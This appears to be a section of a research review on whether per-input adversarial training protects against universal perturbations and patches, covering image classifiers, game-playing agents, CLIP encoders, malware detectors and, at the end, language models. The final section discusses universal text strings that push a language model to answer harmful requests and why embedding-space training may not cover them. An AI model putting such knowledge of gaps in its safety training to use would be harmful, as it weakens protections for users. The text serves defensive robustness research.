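Metzen and colleagues got a less favourable result from training on patches fitted to individual images. They trained networks on Tiny ImageNet with patches of 24 by 24 pixels, about 14 percent of the image. Their "adversarial training" baseline fitted a new patch to every training image, so it wasn't PGD training on small full-image perturbations. Under their strongest universal patches, neither this baseline nor training with a single universal patch was more robust than ordinary training. Meta adversarial training with 1,000 stored patches kept accuracy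 above 50 percent under all the gradient attacks in their main search.

They also ran a random-search attack, which uses no gradients, to check that masked gradients weren't responsible for the result. Accuracy under this attack was 56.9 percent with meta adversarial training, 22.9 percent with training on patches fitted to each image, and 4.8 percent with ordinary training.

The conflict with Rao and colleagues' results probably comes partly from the baseline's weak training attacks. As in Metzen and colleagues' full-image tests, these attacks took five steps from a random start, and many of the steps were tiny. The resulting patches are often still mostly random noise, and Rao and colleagues found that training on random pixels hardly helps. Rao and colleagues' training attacks took 25 steps, and Wu and colleagues' took 30 or more in the best versions.

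Step size can't be the whole explanation. Metzen and colleagues also trained a network on patches shared across a batch, with steps large enough to cross the full pixel range in five moves, and it was only 25.5 percent accurate under the random search. Five steps may be too few to turn random pixels into a strong patch, however large the steps are. Meta adversarial training starts from stored patches instead. It took about two days on one graphics card, compared with 11 hours for ordinary training, but that was only an hour longer than the baseline with five-step patches.

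The results again depended on the attack used in testing. Attacks that started from random pixels worked well against the baseline and the network with shared patches for only a few combinations of step size and momentum. Attacks that started from a shrunken photograph were more effective.

Metzen and colleagues also tested a detector that draws a box around each traffic light in street photographs. The patch was 64 by 64 pixels, covered 0.45 percent of the image and never overlapped a real light. They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed lights and false detections.

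On clean images, all the detectors scored 0.41. The strongest patch reduced the ordinary detector's score to 0.09, mostly by making it report lights that weren't there. The detector trained on one universal patch dropped to 0.26, and the one trained with the best version of meta adversarial training dropped only to 0.38. That version used ten stored patches, which started as crops from real street scenes. The experiment shows that patch training can protect a detector, but it didn't include PGD training, so it doesn't show how a PGD-trained detector would compare.

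### Patterns made without gradients

Some universal perturbations stay within a per-pixel budget but look nothing like the ones PGD finds. Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, borrowed textures that computer-graphics artists use to draw natural-looking surfaces. One of them, Perlin noise, is a smooth random pattern $S(x,y)$. The researchers passed it through a sine function,

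$$G(x,y) = \sin\big(2\pi\phi\, S(x,y)\big),$$

which turns gentle slopes into alternating bands. A larger $\phi$ makes the bands thinner. Four numbers determine the whole pattern, so an attacker can try many patterns without knowing anything about the network.

Co and colleagues tested 1,000 Perlin patterns at a budget of 16 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Their adversarially trained network was a version of Inception-ResNet v2 trained with ensemble adversarial training, not PGD. Ensemble training uses perturbed images, some of which come from other networks, so that the network can't resist attacks merely by distorting its own gradients.

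With one Perlin pattern added to the images, the ordinary version of this network misclassified 58.2 percent of them and the adversarially trained version misclassified 45.9 percent. Both versions misclassified 20.1 percent of the clean images, so the pattern added about 38 points of error to the ordinary network and 26 to the trained one. When the attacker could choose the best of the 1,000 patterns for each image, error rose to 87.0 percent on the ordinary network and 79.4 percent on the trained one.

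The ensemble-trained network was most vulnerable to patterns with broad bands, while thin bands worked best on the ordinary networks. The researchers suggest that gradient attacks produce mostly fine patterns, so training on them protects a network less against coarse ones.

How a PGD-trained network would do against procedural noise is still an open question. Unlike a patch, procedural noise is an ordinary universal perturbation within a budget of 16, so a network with true per-input robustness at 16 would resist it. It could be a useful test for PGD-trained ImageNet models, because gradient masking can't distort the results.

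### Why robustness to one type may not carry over

Robustness to one type of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves this for a simple problem with two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. One strong feature usually equals the correct class. Each of $d$ weak features equals the class times a small number $\eta$, plus random noise with standard deviation 1.

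Take 10,000 weak features with $\eta = 0.02$. Each is almost useless alone, but for class $+1$ their sum averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right about 98 percent of the time. Now consider two attackers:

- One may change every feature by up to 0.04. This moves the average sum from 200 to −200 and ruins a classifier that uses the weak features. The strong feature only drops from 1 to 0.96.
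- The other may change the features by a total of 2, distributed in any way. This is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but it changes the sum of the weak features by only 2.

A classifier can withstand the small widespread change by relying on the strong feature, or the large concentrated change by relying on the weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can average more than 50 percent accuracy across the two attacks, which it could get by always giving the same answer. Real images are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable for them. But a patch is also a large concentrated change, while PGD training prepares a network for small widespread ones.

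Their CIFAR-10 experiments show a milder version of the same conflict. A network trained on per-pixel changes of up to 4 steps was 71.0 percent accurate under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4 percent when the attacker could instead choose, for each image, a perturbation totalling up to 2,000 steps. That total can move at most seven colour values across their full range, while an 8-by-8 patch contains 192. Accuracy fell to 8.7 percent when the alternative was small rotations and shifts.

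Robustness transferred better in the other direction. A network trained on changes of limited total size was 53.4 percent accurate under the per-pixel attack and 53.1 percent accurate when the attacker could choose either type. All these attacks designed a separate change for each input, so the results don't show how much robustness would carry over to a universal attack.

The MNIST results show how a defense against one type of perturbation can be useless against another. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0. The network trained with a per-pixel budget of 0.3 learned filters that output zero for any value below about 0.3, so no allowed change to a black pixel could affect them. A larger change to a few pixels gets through the filters. Gradient attacks miss such changes because the gradient is zero below the threshold, so the network looks robust when tested with them,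 but attacks that don't use gradients break it.

### What it costs to train on several types

The obvious remedy is to train on every type of attack one expects. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. Both run every attack on each image, but one trains only on the perturbation with the highest loss, while the other trains on all of them. The compute for the attacks therefore grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

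A CIFAR-10 network trained on the worst perturbation of either type, per-pixel or total changes, had 61.1 percent accuracy when the attacker could choose between them, compared with 16.4 percent for a network trained only on per-pixel changes. Networks trained on just one type scored 71.0 and 66.2 percent against that type, so the network trained on both was at least 5 points below what a single network could ideally achieve. Training on three types worked much worse on MNIST. The network learned the same threshold trick, and attacks that don't use gradients reduced its accuracy to about 52 percent.

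A network trained on several attacks can also be less accurate against combinations of them. A CIFAR-10 network trained on both per-pixel changes and rotations was 65.7 percent accurate when the attacker could use only one of them, but 56.0 percent accurate when the attacker could combine weaker versions of both.

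## What has been tested beyond image models?

The clearest evidence beyond image classification comes from game-playing agents. Training on per-input perturbations fully protected agents for two Atari games against universal perturbations at a small budget, but doubling the budget made one of them lose almost every point. Versions of CLIP hardened with PGD did much worse against universal patches, which their training didn't cover. In malware detection and language models, the attacker changes a program or text instead of pixel values, so it is often unclear whether the training covers the attack.

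### Game-playing agents

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An attacker can perturb what the agent sees without changing the game. In Pong, for example, the agent may move its paddle to the wrong place even though the attack doesn't affect the ball.

The argument that per-input robustness covers universal attacks carries over to this setting. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let $V_\pi^{\nu}$ be the total reward it expects when the attacker shows it $\nu(s)$ instead of the true state $s$. A universal attacker always shows it $s+v$, which is one of the rules open to a per-input attacker with the same budget. Therefore

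$$\min_{\nu} V_\pi^{\nu} \;\le\; \min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} V_\pi^{\,s \mapsto s+v}.$$

The worst case is harder to find in a game than in classification, because mistakes have consequences later in the game. The perturbation that causes the worst immediate move may not lose the most points over the whole game. An attack such as FGSM, which treats each state separately, can therefore be far from the worst per-input attack even if the network is nearly linear.

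Ordinary adversarial training also works less well in reinforcement learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that adding attacked states to an agent's training experience often makes training unstable or gives little robustness to strong attacks. In Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21, an earlier attempt of this kind raised the score under attack from −21 to only −5.

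Their alternative penalises the agent for changing its behaviour when the attacker perturbs its view. For an agent that assigns a probability to each action, the penalty at state $s$ is

$$\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

where $B(s)$ contains the views the attacker may show and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the two sets of action probabilities differ. The maximum is separate for each state, so this is a per-input method. It resembles TRADES. Zhang and colleagues adapted the approach to several kinds of agent, including deep Q-networks, which estimate the future reward of each action and take the action with the highest estimate.

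A theorem motivates the penalty. Let $D_{\text{TV}}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of actions. Under the worst attack, the agent's expected reward from any starting state falls by at most

$$2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,R_{\max}\;\max_{s}\,\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{\text{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big).$$

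Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step into the future. The bound covers universal attacks too, but it is very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R_{\max} = 1$, the factor in front of the distance is 19,802. Total reward can only lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The theorem therefore improves on that limit only if no perturbation ever changes the action probabilities by more than about 1 percent. It gives a reason to train for stable behaviour, but it isn't useful for certifying a finished agent.

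Researchers later ran universal attacks on deep Q-networks trained with this method to play the video games Pong and Freeway. One attack adapts the DeepFool loop to games, and another precomputes a perturbation from gradients. The table gives average scores over ten games, with the perturbation budgets converted to steps of the 0 to 255 scale.

| Game and agent | Budget | No attack | FGSM on each state | Universal, DeepFool | Universal, gradient |
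|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pong, ordinary | 2.55 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Pong, hardened | 2.55 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Pong, hardened | 5.1 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Pong, hardened | 12.75 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, ordinary | 2.55 | 34.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Freeway, hardened | 2.55 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Freeway, hardened | 5.1 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
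| Freeway, hardened | 12.75 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |

At the smallest budget, the protection is complete, and the Pong agent goes from losing every point to winning every point. At 5.1, however, it does hardly better than an agent without any defence. The likely reason is the size of the perturbations, since the attacks use the same kind as the training, small changes to every pixel. FGSM also defeats the Pong agent at 5.1, so the agent had already lost its per-input robustness at that budget and the guarantee no longer protected it.

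The adversarially trained Freeway agent withstands much larger attack budgets than the Pong agent. At the largest budget it scores 21.1 under all three attacks, which suggests that it may have stopped reacting to the screen and now repeats a fixed pattern of actions. Always walking forward in Freeway still gets the chicken across fairly often, whereas a Pong player who ignores the ball loses points. If the Freeway agent is ignoring the screen, some of the difference between the games comes from their rules rather than the training.

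The gap between universal and per-input attacks seems smaller in these games than in image classification. Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost far more accuracy to per-input PGD than to a universal perturbation, but the hardened Pong agent either withstands both kinds of attack or fails against both. This may be because the screens of a simple game look alike, so a perturbation that works on one has a good chance of working on the next. Photographs vary more, and a perturbation that works on a photo of a frog may not work on one of a truck.

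At 5.1, the universal attacks do more damage in Pong than FGSM does, so −14.6 overstates the agent's per-input robustness. The score also varied a lot between games, with a standard deviation of 8.8.

Visual foresight, another defence in the same tests, shows that a defence can withstand a per-input attack but fail against universal ones. It predicts the current screen from earlier ones and raises an alarm if the predicted and actual screens lead to different estimates of the actions' value. It then uses the prediction to choose the action. In Pong, this restored the perfect score of 21.0 under FGSM, the per-input attack, at all three budgets. At a budget of 2.55, however, the score was 0.7 under the DeepFool-based universal attack and −21.0 under the gradient-based one, possibly because a universal perturbation is already present in the earlier screens and carries over into the prediction.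 Visual foresight doesn't train the agent on perturbed inputs, so its failure isn't evidence against adversarial training.

Universal attacks are also the more realistic threat in games, because the attacker only has to alter each new screen as it arrives. An ordinary agent looks at several recent screens at once, and FGSM computes its perturbation for all of them together, so an FGSM attacker also has to alter screens already in the agent's memory. The universal attack is faster too, although both are fast enough for the roughly 16 milliseconds between screens. In Pong, adding a stored perturbation took 0.027 milliseconds, compared with 1.3 milliseconds for computing an FGSM perturbation.

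### Hardened versions of CLIP

CLIP converts images and texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that give their positions in a shared space. It classifies a photograph by finding the text, such as "a photo of a dog", whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. Many larger systems that answer questions about images use CLIP's image encoder as their first stage, so a weakness in the encoder can affect all of them.

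Two methods harden the encoder with PGD. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the encoder $f$ on labelled photographs. Let $t_k$ be the text embedding for class $k$ and $y$ the correct class. For each photograph, PGD looks for the perturbation that maximises

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_y)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(\cos(f(x+\delta),\,t_k)/\tau\big)},$$

and training then lowers this loss. The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences count. This is Mądry and colleagues' procedure with text embeddings in place of a normal output layer.

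FARE, from Schlarmann and colleagues in 2024, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy $f_0$ of the original encoder, and PGD maximises

$$\big\|f(x+\delta) - f_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

Training then moves the perturbed photograph's embedding towards the original encoder's embedding of the clean photograph. Systems built on the original CLIP can therefore use the hardened encoder without further training.

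Limiting how far an attack can move an image's embedding helps protect its label. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, and a photograph's similarity is 0.30 to "dog" and 0.24 to "cat". If no allowed perturbation moves the image embedding by more than 0.02, neither similarity can change by more than 0.02. The similarity to "dog" stays at 0.28 or higher and the similarity to "cat" at 0.26 or lower, so the label is still "dog". This holds whether the attacker computes a new perturbation for each photograph or uses the same one for all of them.

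*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) tested universal perturbations and patches on both kinds of encoder. The hardened encoders, FARE-2 and TeCoA-2, were trained with a per-pixel budget of 2. The table gives the average and range of untargeted attack success rates over eight tests.

| Universal attack | FARE-2: average (%) | FARE-2: range (%) | TeCoA-2: average (%) | TeCoA-2: range (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
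| Perturbation limited by total length | 58.3 | 23.2 to 93.1 | 27.0 | 6.9 to 46.4 |
| Patch | 96.2 | 88.8 to 99.9 | 95.8 | 88.5 to 99.9 |

Both attacks allow perturbations outside the set used in training. The first limits a perturbation's length, the square root of the sum of its squared changes, rather than the change to each value. A 224-by-224 photograph has 150,528 colour values, and shifting all of them by 2, the limit used in training, gives a length of about 776. An attacker can reach about the same length by shifting only 1,500 values, or 1 percent of the photograph, by 20, which is ten times the training limit. A patch also confines its changes to a small part of the photograph, and those changes can be even larger.

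*X-Transfer Attacks* gives this mismatch as the likely reason for the encoders' vulnerability, and treats it as well established that adversarial training can defend against universal perturbations. The results fit that explanation. The patches, which are furthest from the training set, succeed nearly every time, while TeCoA-2 withstands most of the length-limited perturbations. The encoders do worse against patches than Wu and colleagues' PGD-trained traffic-sign networks, which got some protection from training on full-image perturbations.

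TeCoA-2 does much better than FARE-2 against length-limited perturbations but no better against patches. The training goals may explain this. TeCoA only trains the encoder to keep photographs in the correct class, whereas FARE trains it to preserve the whole embedding, including details that don't matter for the label. Two encoders are too few to test this guess. FARE-2's success rates range from 23.2 to 93.1 percent, so the choice of test images and classes matters a great deal.

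### Changing a program that still has to run

Malware detection involves constraints that image classification doesn't. A typical detector converts a program into a list of features, for instance a 1 for each permission the program requests and a 0 for each it doesn't. A feature-space attack changes these numbers directly, while a problem-space attack changes the program itself, which must still run and do its harmful work afterwards.

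Many changes in feature space don't correspond to any working program. For example, the gradient might indicate that changing the feature for permission to send text messages from 1 to 0 would fool the detector. But a program that steals money by sending expensive text messages needs that permission. Adding features is usually easier than removing them, though added code can bring other features with it.

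A universal attack in problem space makes the same change to every program. In feature space, this doesn't amount to one fixed perturbation. Suppose the change adds requests for internet access and location. A program that has neither permission gets two new features, while a program that already has internet access gets only one. Per-input robustness still covers the attack as long as every resulting feature change lies in the trained set $S$. If $\varphi$ extracts the features and $T$ is the attacker's change, the condition is

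$$\varphi(T(z)) - \varphi(z) \in S \quad\text{for every malicious program } z.$$

A defender who trains in feature space runs into problems with both a small and a large $S$. A small $S$ may leave out changes that an attacker can easily make, such as adding harmless material to a program. A large $S$ contains an enormous number of feature combinations that no working program has. With 1,000 absent features, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to add exactly ten. Training on such combinations lowers the detector's accuracy by teaching it to resist attacks that nobody can carry out.

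An experiment on Android malware instead used universal changes to working programs to guide the training. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector then succeeded only about 20 percent of the time. The detector also caught about 3 percent fewer malicious programs when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of harmless ones. The researchers concluded that this protected the detector better than training in feature space, because universal changes reveal specific weaknesses that an attacker can exploit in practice.

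Like many of the image experiments, that conclusion favours training on universal perturbations, but for a partly different reason. The two training methods differ both in whether inputs share a perturbation and in whether the perturbed programs could exist. Training on working programs, each changed differently, could separate the two effects.

*StratDef* (2022) reports a milder universal attack on malware detectors. The attacker uses adversarial examples made with sets of changes that had each worked on several malicious programs. DREBIN, a collection of Android programs, had 1,541 of these examples, and SLEIPNIR, a collection of Windows programs, had 2,217. Most of the detectors lost hardly any accuracy, and the paper's own defence mostly stayed above 90 percent. *StratDef* attributes this to the large share of weak examples, which the defences catch more easily.

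This test is much easier than the universal attacks on image models, because it selects changes that happen to recur instead of searching for one change that works on as many programs as possible. The result also covers defences in general, so it can't show how much protection comes from per-input adversarial training.

### Language models and perturbations that aren't text

Adversarial training of language models faces a similar mismatch. An attacker who wants a model to answer a harmful request can change only the text, and text changes in whole tokens, which are words or parts of words. PGD needs quantities it can change by small amounts, so training usually perturbs the model's internal representations of the text instead.

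A language model first turns each token into an embedding. Adversarial training in embedding space adds a perturbation to each one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(\theta,\, e(x)+\delta,\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $e(x)$ is its list of embeddings, $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of the $i$-th token, and $y$ is the safe reply, usually a refusal. PGD searches for the perturbation that makes the model least likely to refuse, and the weight update then makes a refusal more likely under that perturbation. Training also includes ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could lower its loss by refusing everything.

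Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations at an intermediate layer of the model and trains the rest of the network to behave well despite the perturbation. The hope is that intermediate layers represent properties such as whether a request is harmful more directly than individual words do, so that a small perturbation there could imitate the effect of many different texts.

Both methods closely resemble PGD training because they compute a new perturbation for each request. A universal text string differs from these training perturbations in several ways, one of which is that an attacker adds the same string to many different requests.

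Token replacements can be much larger than the perturbations used in training. Suppose the embeddings of two tokens are 5 units apart and the training budget is 1. Replacing one token with the other changes the embedding by five times the largest perturbation allowed in training, so training leaves out a change that anyone could type. PGD can reach every point within 1 unit of the original embedding, but almost none of those points correspond to a real token, so training also covers many inputs that no attacker could type.

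A string also adds new embeddings to the input, while $\delta$ only moves embeddings that are already there. A defender could handle this by adding twenty placeholder tokens to each request during training and perturbing those too. If the perturbation budget were large enough to turn a placeholder's embedding into that of any real token, the perturbations allowed in training would include every twenty-token string, and a model that was truly robust to all of them would also resist universal strings of that length. But such a large budget would also allow a vast range of meaningless inputs, and the model might well lose much of its usefulness in learning to resist them.

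Inside the network, the string also perturbs each request differently. Each layer combines information from different tokens, so the string's effect on the activations depends on the rest of the text. Similarly, in the malware case, one change to a program produces different changes in its features. The guarantee allows for this variation because per-input training permits a different perturbation for each request. But it applies only if the changes in the activations stay within the trained budget, and nothing in the training ensures that they do.

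Protection can still carry over to text, even without a guarantee. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters on perturbed embeddings and found that the models also became substantially more resistant to attacks that use real text. PGD training on full-image perturbations carried over much less reliably to patches, so the gap between embeddings and text may be smaller than the geometry suggests.

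Those attacks search for a text to fit a particular request. If no string up to a certain length worked on any request, no universal string up to that length could work either, so the order of the risks applies here as well. However, a search covers only a tiny share of the possible strings, and a string that works on many requests may be easier to find when the search uses many requests together. A low success rate for attacks on single requests is therefore encouraging, but testers should also try known universal strings.
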